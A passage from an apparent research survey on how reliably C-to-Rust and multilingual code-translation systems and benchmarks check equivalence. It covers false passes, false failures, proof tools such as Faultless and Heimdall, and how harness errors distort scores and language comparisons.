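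| RustMap | 94 programs | 14 | 1 | – |
| AdaTrans | 100 programs | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| Fluorine | 286 files | 6 | 0 | 88% (integers) |
| SACTOR | 34 programs | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 utilities | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| His2Trans | 8 libraries | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| RustAssure | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | 0 | – |
| Syzygy | 1 program | 1 | 0 | – |
| PtrTrans | 1 library | 1 | 0 | 91% |

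Some zeros in the fourth column mean that no verdict was released, rather than that the check rejected the translation. RustAssure, Syzygy and PtrTrans released no verdicts on their defective translations, and RustMap released none for 13 of its 14.

Of the 160 defects, 93 are wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 others, the Rust differs from the C because it contains a bug fix or matches a recorded expected output. The last defect involves shifting a negative number.

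The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations, 56 of which had an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the defect. For three of the other five, it ran such an input but compared only part of the output.

Low figures in the last column mean the re-test probably missed many defects. For C2SaferRust, the harness caught only a fifth of the 1,892 planted bugs, and many of those it missed were in code that the inputs never ran. The one utility in which Hassnain found no defects could easily contain some.

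The exact total of 160 also depends on judgment. A language-model assistant grouped the differences into defects and decided which to exclude. A person who judged 12 of the cases without seeing the assistant's decisions disagreed with it on whether to count two of them. The inputs that expose the differences don't depend on these decisions, and anyone can run them.

### Undefined behavior

C leaves the result of some operations undefined, so a translation can't be wrong about them. In the hexagonal-number function, for example, the product no longer fits in a signed 32-bit integer once $n$ reaches 32769, so a Rust version that returns something else there is still consistent with the C. At $n = 3$ the C result is well defined, so returning 9 instead of 15 is a defect.

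Hassnain therefore counted a difference only if the C program passed three checks on that input:

- It ran without warnings from tools that detect invalid memory use and undefined operations, under two compilers.
- It gave the same results at three optimization levels, since results that change with the level can reveal a read from uninitialized memory.
- It gave the same results whether the `char` type was signed or unsigned, which C leaves to the compiler.

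Hassnain also excluded inputs that break a precondition stated in the original's name, comments or documentation. Together, the exclusions for undefined behavior and broken preconditions removed 12 of the 180 candidate defects. Hassnain removed three more under rules added after seeing the cases, such as one for values that the C standard leaves unspecified.

Without such a rule, fuzzing produces many false alarms. When Hassnain fuzzed 36 of VERT's defective functions for 30 seconds each, the fuzzer reported failures in 24, but only six were real differences on inputs for which the C code's behavior is well defined.

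### Three failures in detail

VERT's records list the hexagonal-number function as having passed both random testing and bounded verification. In the released proof harness, the Rust function runs on the fixed value 12, and the oracle then runs on a symbolic value that can only be 0 or 1. No run reaches the assertion. Giving both functions the symbolic value wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, because the functions agree on 0 and 1.

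The same fault affected all 90 bounded-verification passes in VERT's records, as none of the proofs reached its assertion. The released command for random testing wouldn't have helped much either, because it only replays saved inputs, and only two of the 506 benchmark programs came with any. VERT's records don't show how the original random tests ran, so those tests may have used fresh inputs.

SACTOR failed for a simpler reason. In its translation of a poker program called Holdem-Odds, one function returns true for every card. SACTOR's own test detects the mistake and prints a failure message, but then exits with code 0, which conventionally means success. SACTOR checks only the exit code, so it accepted the translation.

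C2SaferRust starts from a faithful but unsafe Rust version of a program and asks a model to rewrite it. One of its programs is `tail`, which prints the end of a file. The option `-c 3` asks for the last three bytes, while `-n 3` asks for the last three lines. The rewritten code reads `-c` correctly but stores the choice in a new local variable. The rest of the program checks a global variable that never changes, so it prints lines. Take a file with four lines, `one`, `two`, `three` and `four`:

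| Command | C output | Rust output |
|---|---|---|
| `tail -c 3` | `ur` and a line break | `two`, `three` and `four` on separate lines |

The rule-based version that the model started from agrees with the C code, so the model's rewrite introduced the defect. C2SaferRust's log records the rewrite as passing its tests. When Hassnain ran those tests again on the released program, one failed because of this defect. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The log and the released code could come from different versions.

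### What the other checks missed

Some checks ran many inputs but missed failures outside the range they tested. Syzygy's translation of a compression program passed a million random tests with inputs of 10 to 10 million characters. On an empty input, the translation produces no output, while the C program writes a final block. AdaTrans accepted a program that crashes at $n = 1$, a value its fuzzer never tried.

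In a text-buffer library, `buffer_append_n` should append a given number of characters, but the Rust version ignores the number. When called to append one character of `hello`, it appends all five. His2Trans ran 14 tests of its own, but none of them calls this function. The project's original test does call it, and fails.

In other cases the tests missed the difference because of how they compared the programs. RustMap's translation of the compression program bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every output, so the ordinary decompressor rejects its files. RustMap's check first passed the output through a recovery tool, which salvaged the data. C2SaferRust's translation of `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, loses 4,095 bytes of the file used in its own acceptance test. That test sends the output to a device that always reports a full disk, and compares only the exit status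 and error message.

RustAssure's faulty translation is of a C library that reads CSV files. With one option set, the C library distinguishes an empty field from an empty pair of quotation marks, but the Rust version treats them alike. The difference appears only in a call to a user-supplied function, and RustAssure's check replaces such calls with stand-ins. PtrTrans's faulty translation searches a tree of points on a plane but never looks below the root. The PtrTrans paper reports the project as 87.5% equivalent but gives no verdicts for individual functions.

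ACTOR's defects are often less serious. Of the 26 defective translations it accepted, 14 differ from the original C code only in how they read numbers. For example, C's usual number-reading functions accept a space before a number, as in `" 12"`, while Rust's standard parser rejects it. Whether this matters depends on the input domain, as with the number parsers in Python and Java.

### Checks that worked

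The re-test also offers evidence for these methods. Fluorine's fuzzer had rejected all six defective files that Hassnain found in its release. The researchers had mistakenly published each experiment's first attempt instead of the later one that passed, which affected 20 of the 286 files.

One of the six should combine four bytes into a single 32-bit number. The Rust version shifts each byte before widening it, which leaves the byte unchanged, and then adds the four. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returns 337 instead of 775,475,992. Almost any random input exposes this error, and the fuzzer logged the file as not equivalent.

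ACTOR's tests also held up when Hassnain replayed 1,129 of its recorded inputs and compared the outputs in full. The inputs exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. So ACTOR's comparison of outputs seems reliable, and ACTOR accepted 26 defective translations because its inputs didn't expose the defects.

### Why "not proved" doesn't mean "different"

A failed proof shows that two programs differ only if the solver finds an input that exposes the difference. Otherwise, the result is unknown. In *Faultless*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) measured how often the result is unknown. They built their tool to check decompilers, which reconstruct source code from compiled programs. It compares two C functions and returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent".

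Faultless matches each loop in one function with a loop in the other and uses induction, so it doesn't need to limit the number of iterations. If both loops start in the same state, and one iteration always has the same effect in both, their states stay equal however long they run. This works poorly when only one function has a loop. A correct Rust version of the hexagonal-number function could add $4i - 3$ for each $i$ from 1 to $n$, but a tool that pairs loops would probably fail to prove it equivalent to $n(2n-1)$.

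Dramko and colleagues compared Faultless with unit tests on 881 functions that a model had reconstructed:

| | Proved equivalent | Not proved | Faultless crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 525 | 81 | 168 |
| Failed the tests | 6 | 70 | 31 |

The two methods agree on 87.2% of the functions when the crashes are left out. With the crashes included, Faultless proved 68% of the functions that passed their tests. Some of the other 249 may be false passes, but the proof attempts don't show which.

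A second experiment used pairs that should be equivalent because one function came from compiling and decompiling the other. Faultless proved only 43% to 51% of them, depending on the compiler's optimization level. The researchers then examined 30 of the unproved pairs by hand:

| Reason for the missing proof | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Software bugs, faulty data or unsupported features | 17 |
| Limits of the proof method | 9 |
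| The functions really differ | 4 |

If a benchmark maker had rejected all 30, 26 of the rejections would have lacked any evidence of a difference.

A verdict of "equivalent" can also be wrong. Six functions failed their tests even though Faultless had proved them equivalent. One failure was a false alarm caused by undefined behavior in the test code, but the other five exposed gaps in the tool. For example, it currently treats a function that sets every value in a linked list to 0 as equivalent to one that sets them all to 1.

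Faultless also treats integers as unlimited in size where it can. This suits decompiled code, where the original integer sizes are often unclear. But in benchmark solutions, it could hide an overflow in the function that averages two integers.

### Testing the proof tool itself

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) is the only system in the survey whose check had been tested on wrong translations. It translates eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. It runs the compiled C and Rust versions symbolically and uses a solver to check whether their return values, stored data or emitted events can ever differ.

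One of their examples is a program that counts how often each process reads a file. It has two paths, adding 1 if the process already has a counter and creating a counter with the value 1 if it doesn't. If a translation started new counters at 0, the solver would return a process without a counter as an input that exposes the error. For a correct translation, it would find no process, starting data or stored entry that gives a different result from the original.

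Heimdall proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent. It only partly proved three others, and the remaining three exceeded its limits. In a comparison on 51 programs, coding agents working without Heimdall's checks produced code that compiled for every program, but the solver could confirm only 6 to 11 translations per model.

These proofs assume that every call to the kernel succeeds and that uninitialized memory contains zeros. Dasu and colleagues chose these assumptions so that the Rust version could fix common safety bugs in the C and still count as equivalent. The proofs therefore don't cover failed calls, which a careless translation might well handle incorrectly.

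To test Heimdall, the researchers changed single fields in compiled programs, kept the 119 changes that affected behavior, and had the checker compare each altered program with its original. It caught all 119. A checker that missed 2.5% of such changes would have only about a 5% chance of catching them all. The researchers also checked Heimdall's model of single instructions against an independent interpreter, and its results for ten whole programs against the Linux kernel. These tests are much better evidence than a success rate alone, although a single changed field may be easier to detect than a language model's mistake.

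Hassnain couldn't include Heimdall in the re-test because its programs run only in the kernel.

### Six interpreters on unseen tests

A translation of a larger program can pass every test provided and still behave differently from the original. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used a system called Reboot to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Reboot worked on each translation until it passed every test provided. The researchers then ran tests that Reboot had never used. They wrote about ten test programs for each interpreter, expanded the set with a coding agent, and took the expected outputs from the original C interpreter.

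| Interpreter | Provided tests passed | Unseen tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| wren | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (91.8%) |
| awk | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (78.8%) |
| gnu-bc | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (78.6%) |
| mujs | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (74.8%) |
| picoc | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) |
| pocketpy | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (61.6%) |

The provided tests ran 74% to 88% of the lines in the C programs, so their coverage wasn't especially low, but they had also guided the repairs.

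Wang and colleagues also ran the official JavaScript test suite on mujs, a JavaScript interpreter. The original C program passes 9,853 of the tests, and the Rust translation passes 8,268 of those (83.9%). Another translation, which they made without Reboot's method of adding one language feature at a time, passed only 35.9% of the official tests. Both translations passed all 187 provided tests, so a benchmark with just those tests would have scored them equally.

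Each result comes from a single run. The gap should be smaller for a ten-line function than for an interpreter, which has thousands of lines that could contain errors.

### From translation systems to benchmarks

The defect rates in the re-test don't apply to multilingual benchmarks. The eleven systems qualified for it because they had released their code, and their translations range from single functions to whole programs. Many of the translations also came from models that are now old.

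VERT's results are the most relevant to benchmarks because its test programs come mostly from competitive programming and are similar in size to benchmark problems. The hexagonal-number function is named `f_gold`, like the reference solutions in the TransCoder set. Short, simple functions can be wrong after passing both a fuzzer and a model checker if nobody has confirmed that the checks can reject a wrong translation. A benchmark's test harness needs the same confirmation, because a harness that reads only an exit code can repeat SACTOR's mistake in every problem.

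Solvers are harder than fuzzing to apply across many languages. Heimdall can compare C with Rust because both compile to the same instructions, and RustAssure and VERT also rely on a shared low-level form. Python and Java share no such form by default, and Python's integers have no size limit. Simplifying assumptions can also remove the differences that matter. Yang and colleagues restrict strings to ASCII when comparing C with Rust, which would hide the emoji defect in the edit-distance function. Fuzzing needs only a way to convert inputs and outputs for each language, so it is more practical for a benchmark with 14 languages.

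Inputs that make the C++ solution overflow belong in the tests when Python is the source language, but not when C++ is. A benchmark that uses the same tests in both directions has to exclude these inputs from the input domain or give the C++ solution a wider integer type.

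## When is a correct translation marked wrong, and what do both errors do to scores?

A C program that calls `sqrt` usually has to be linked with C's math library, which on Linux is done with `gcc file.c -o file -lm`. A harness that leaves out `-lm` will typically report a compilation error, which is a false failure if the program is a correct translation.

In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi and colleagues looked for correct translations that were marked wrong. They ran 6,164 translation tasks from Avatar, CodeNet and EvalPlus in C, C++, Java, Python and Go. About 600 of GPT-4o's translations failed, and they inspected 150 of these by hand. When a program passed after they corrected only the compiler flags or other settings, they attributed the failure to the evaluation. They also checked how often some of the problems occurred with DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder.

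| Problem | What happens | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Missing compiler flag | The harness doesn't link a library that the program needs | – |
| Inherited time limit | A correct Python or Java program exceeds a limit set for C++ | – |
| Faulty test conversion | A model converts a Python test to Java with a wrong type or assertion | 5–10% of the EvalPlus cases |
| Uncalled entry point | The program defines the right function but never calls it, so it prints nothing | About 5% |
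| Extra text | The model's explanation ends up in the program | Under 1% for two models, about 5% for Magicoder |
| Huge arrays | A C program reserves too much memory, in some cases over 16 GB | Under 1% |

EvalPlus has 164 problems, so faulty conversion affected roughly 8 to 16 of them. The rate fell below 1% when the prompt for converting the tests specified the Java types. The rate for uncalled entry points is less certain. It is about 5% in the paper's table but "low" in the text, which means under 1% on the paper's scale.

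Some of these failures are not strictly false failures. A program that prints nothing isn't equivalent to one that prints the answer, even if adding one line would fix it. Because the frequency of such cases depends on the model, Rabbi and colleagues separate them from harness faults. They also classify faulty test conversion as model-dependent, since a model converted the tests. But a correct translation that fails a wrong test is a false failure, whoever wrote the test.

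The study gives no overall false-failure rate. The rate would be about 10% if all of the roughly 600 failed translations were correct, but the paper describes many genuine errors among them, so the actual rate is lower. Each of the three annotators read a separate set of failures, so nobody can tell how often they would have agreed. This matters most for borderline cases, such as deciding whether a slow program is acceptable.

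A faithful translation can also fail because its source program fails. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) ran AVATAR's source programs before any model translated them. Of 499 programs, 54 failed to compile, crashed or gave a wrong output on their own tests. Some of these only needed a different version of Python. Kowalczuk and colleagues removed all 54, but a benchmark that kept them could penalize faithful translations of more than a tenth of its programs.

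### Extracting the program from the answer

Before a harness can compile a translation, it must separate the code from anything else in the model's answer. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied four extraction rules to the same answers from eight small open models. The table gives the share of translations that passed for three of them.

| Extraction rule | Codestral | Dolphin-Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
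| Remove only the code-block markers | 23.68% | 24.43% | 11.25% |
| Also remove known opening phrases | 53.30% | 26.02% | 17.41% |
| Keep only code blocks labeled with the target language | 53.57% | 25.25% | 0.00% |
| Judge each line as code or text, and repair missing markers | 56.29% | 27.53% | 17.91% |

Codestral, a model trained for code, scores slightly below the general-purpose Dolphin-Mixtral under the simplest rule but leads it by almost 29 percentage points under the most flexible one. Llama 3 scores zero under a rule that requires the answer to continue a code block opened in the prompt, because its answers didn't do that.

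A score that counts extra text as a failure measures how well a model follows formatting instructions as well as how well it translates, and here formatting had the larger effect. Someone who needs code that runs without editing might still want such a score. The models tested here are old, and newer ones probably follow formatting instructions better.

### How strict should the comparison be?

A stricter comparison catches more wrong translations, but it also rejects more harmless differences, such as rounding in the last digit.

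Suppose a model produces 1,000 translations and 900 are correct. The figures below are invented to show how the choice of comparison could change the result.

| Comparison | Correct translations rejected | Wrong translations accepted | Wrong verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 45 | 4 | 49 | 85.9% |
| Small tolerance | 9 | 10 | 19 | 90.1% |
| Large tolerance | 2 | 40 | 42 | 93.8% |

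The small tolerance works best here because most translations are correct, so rejecting even a small share of them produces many wrong verdicts. For a weaker model with only 300 correct translations, the exact comparison would be better, with 43 wrong verdicts against 73 for the small tolerance at the same error rates.

Return types raise the same problem. Fan and colleagues show a model's C# translation of a JavaScript function that failed because it returned an integer array, `int[]`, when the tests expected a `List<int>`. A JavaScript array can reasonably become either one. Fan and colleagues classify this as a translation error, which is fair if the model was given the expected signature. Otherwise, it had to pick a type without that information, and a harness that converted between the two types could have tested what the function does.

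Among the failures that Fan and colleagues sampled, wrong signatures made up about 35% on G-TransEval, a benchmark of 400 problems in five languages, and 20% on the cleaned TransCoder set. Some of these signatures are real defects, for example when the chosen type is too small for the values.

Time limits involve a similar choice. A tight limit rejects correct programs in slower languages, while a generous one accepts translations that replace a fast algorithm with a slow one. Rabbi and colleagues suggest scaling the limit to each target language, which seems better than using the C++ limit for every language.

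### What the errors do to a score

Let $p$ be the true share of correct translations. Let $a$ be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong translations that pass, and $b$ the false-failure rate, the share of correct translations that fail. The observed score is then

$$\text{observed} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

Suppose a model translates 90% of problems correctly into both Java and Swift, and each harness accepts 10% of the wrong translations. The Java harness rejects 1% of the correct translations, and the Swift harness rejects 5%.

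| | Java | Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translations that pass | 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
| Wrong translations that pass | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.0% | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.0% |
| Observed score | 90.1% | 86.5% |

Swift looks 3.6 points harder, although the model handles both languages equally well. If the false-pass rates are equal, the apparent gap is $p$ times the difference in false-failure rates, so false failures distort comparisons most when models are good. A perfect model would score $1-b$, or 95% in Swift.

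A false-pass rate of 10% may be too low for strong models. In the HumanEval+ results, the larger test suite rejected 39 of GPT-4's 164 solutions, and 20 of those 39 had passed the original tests, a false-pass rate of about 51%. For StarCoder, a much weaker model, the rate was 7% (8 of 116). GPT-4's rate is probably higher because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler. Since the false-pass rate depends on the model as well as the tests, a rate measured on one model can't be used to correct every model's score.

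The two errors can also offset each other, so a plausible score doesn't show that the individual verdicts are sound. With $p = 0.90$, $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.05$, the observed score is 90.5%, close to the true 90%. Yet out of 1,000 translations, the harness would reject 45 correct ones and accept 50 wrong ones.

Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare, because the number of tests per problem varies. *TransLibEval* (2025) lists the averages for earlier benchmarks: 1.0 for CodeNet, 5.0 for G-TransEval, 8.1 for PolyHumanEval and 25.1 for AVATAR. All else being equal, a wrong translation is more likely to pass on CodeNet than on AVATAR.

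### Are some languages really harder?

On PolyHumanEval, CodeLlama-13B translated 86.16% of programs correctly into Python but only 66.93% out of it. Tao and colleagues conclude that models write Python well but have trouble understanding it. Their experiments and the benchmark's design rule out several other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The wording of the prompt | The gap was 18 to 22 points with four different prompts |
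| The number of examples in the prompt | It was 19 to 21 points with none, one or two |
| One unusual model | It was 11 to 24 points across seven models |
| Different or impossible problems | All languages have the same 164 problems, each with a solution that passes |

The comparison changes both the source and the target language, but Tao and colleagues also tested CodeLlama-13B on every other pair. Its average score on the 156 pairs that don't involve Python works out to 71.6%, so about 14.6 points of the 19.2-point gap come from having Python as the target and 4.7 from having it as the source.

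Each target language uses the same tests whatever the source, so unequal tests can't easily explain the 4.7 points. Tao and colleagues suggest that compact Python constructions, such as list comprehensions, confuse the model. When they had the model rewrite the Python in a plainer style before translating, the average rose from 66.93% to 69.70%, which fits their explanation.

This difficulty seems to fade in newer models. Yuki and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on HumanEval-X++ with source programs in six languages. Its average varied little by source language, from 51.7% for JavaScript to 53.3% for Java, with Python at 51.8%.

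False failures could explain some of the larger part of the gap, which comes from the target language. Suppose CodeLlama-13B were equally accurate in both directions, the Python harness rejected no correct translations, and the false-pass rate were 10% everywhere. The harnesses for the other languages would then have to reject about 23% of correct translations to produce the whole gap, which seems implausible when every reference solution passes. But a 5% rejection rate would still account for about four points, and the experiments don't rule it out.

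Even a real difference in scores between languages may come mainly from programs that don't compile. When Yuki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B further, its passing translations from C++ to Julia rose from 58 to 123 out of 158, while compilation errors fell from 99 to 35.

Changing the benchmark can also shrink a language gap or reverse it. Fan and colleagues tested the same models on G-TransEval and the cleaned TransCoder set, with these average scores:

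| Model | G-TransEval, into Python | G-TransEval, into C++ | TransCoder, into Python | TransCoder, into C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.35% | 84.00% | 90.30% | 88.83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.27% | 85.86% | 88.61% | 92.15% |

On G-TransEval, translating into C++ looks much harder than translating into Python. On the TransCoder set, the gap almost disappears for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reverses for GPT-3.5. Fan and colleagues attribute the change to the function signatures. In G-TransEval, 40% of the types are C++ library types such as resizable lists, compared with 7% in the TransCoder set, so a model has more chances to choose a type that the tests don't accept. Remaining faults in the Python references could also lower the TransCoder scores for translation into Python.

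The wording of a prompt can also create a gap. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 26 models on a range of coding tasks. One prompt template was "write a {lang} script", which became "write a Java script" for Java. Several models wrote JavaScript instead, which failed every test.

In Gao and colleagues' results, only six of the 26 models did at least ten points better in Python than in Java when writing programs from descriptions, and four did better in Java. They report that almost all the models did 10 to 20 points better in Python, which these results don't support.

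### Scores near the ceiling

Many recent scores on these benchmarks are above 90%:

| Benchmark | Published | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyHumanEval with added tests, Python and Java only | October 2025 | GPT-5 | 99.0% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.9% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% |
| TRACE, based on the cleaned TransCoder set | March 2026 | Claude 4 with extended reasoning | 95.5% |
| | | Claude 4 | 93.4% |
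| G-TransEval | August 2026 | GPT-3.5 | 93.2% |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.9% |
| Cleaned TransCoder set | August 2026 | GPT-3.5 | 90.1% |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.8% |

The PolyHumanEval scores come from Gao and colleagues, who added tests from EvalPlus to the benchmark. GPT-5 scored 98.4% from Python to Java and 99.6% from Java to Python, so the large gap that CodeLlama-13B showed has almost disappeared for this pair. Stronger models are available by late 2026, but they can improve on GPT-5's scores by at most a point or two.

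Gao and colleagues ran PolyHumanEval's Java solutions on the added tests and removed the tests that caused type or overflow problems. Removing them prevents false failures if the inputs were too large for the Java signature. Like the input filter in TRACE, it can also hide a reference solution that overflows on a valid input.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by only 1.1 points. Each model produced 984 translations (164 problems, two directions and three prompts), so the gap is about 11 translations. The harness could create that gap by wrongly rejecting one model's Java translations of four problems under all three prompts. At the rate Rabbi and colleagues report, faulty test conversion would affect two to four times as many problems. Chance matters too, because the standard error of a 98% score on 164 problems is about 1.1 points.

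A benchmark fault that affects every model equally lowers all the scores but doesn't change the differences between them. A fault can change the ranking only if it affects some models more than others, for example when one model happens to use the expected type or has memorised a wrong reference solution.

This may help explain why GPT-3.5, from 2023, scores 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both of Fan and colleagues' single-function benchmarks. The 29 Java-to-Python tasks that no model in TRACE solved are about 6% of the Python problems with tests, so even a few faulty references among them would outweigh that lead. On ClassEval-T, where models translate whole classes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 22.9% and GPT-3.5 scores 18.8%.

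A large difference can also be misleading. In TRACE, Gong and colleagues report a pass rate of 62.5% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 31 points below Claude 4. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a point of Claude Sonnet 4 on PolyHumanEval. It may be weaker on the TRACE problems, but the two Gemini models could also have the same low score because they share a formatting problem. Reading a sample of their failed answers would show which explanation is right.
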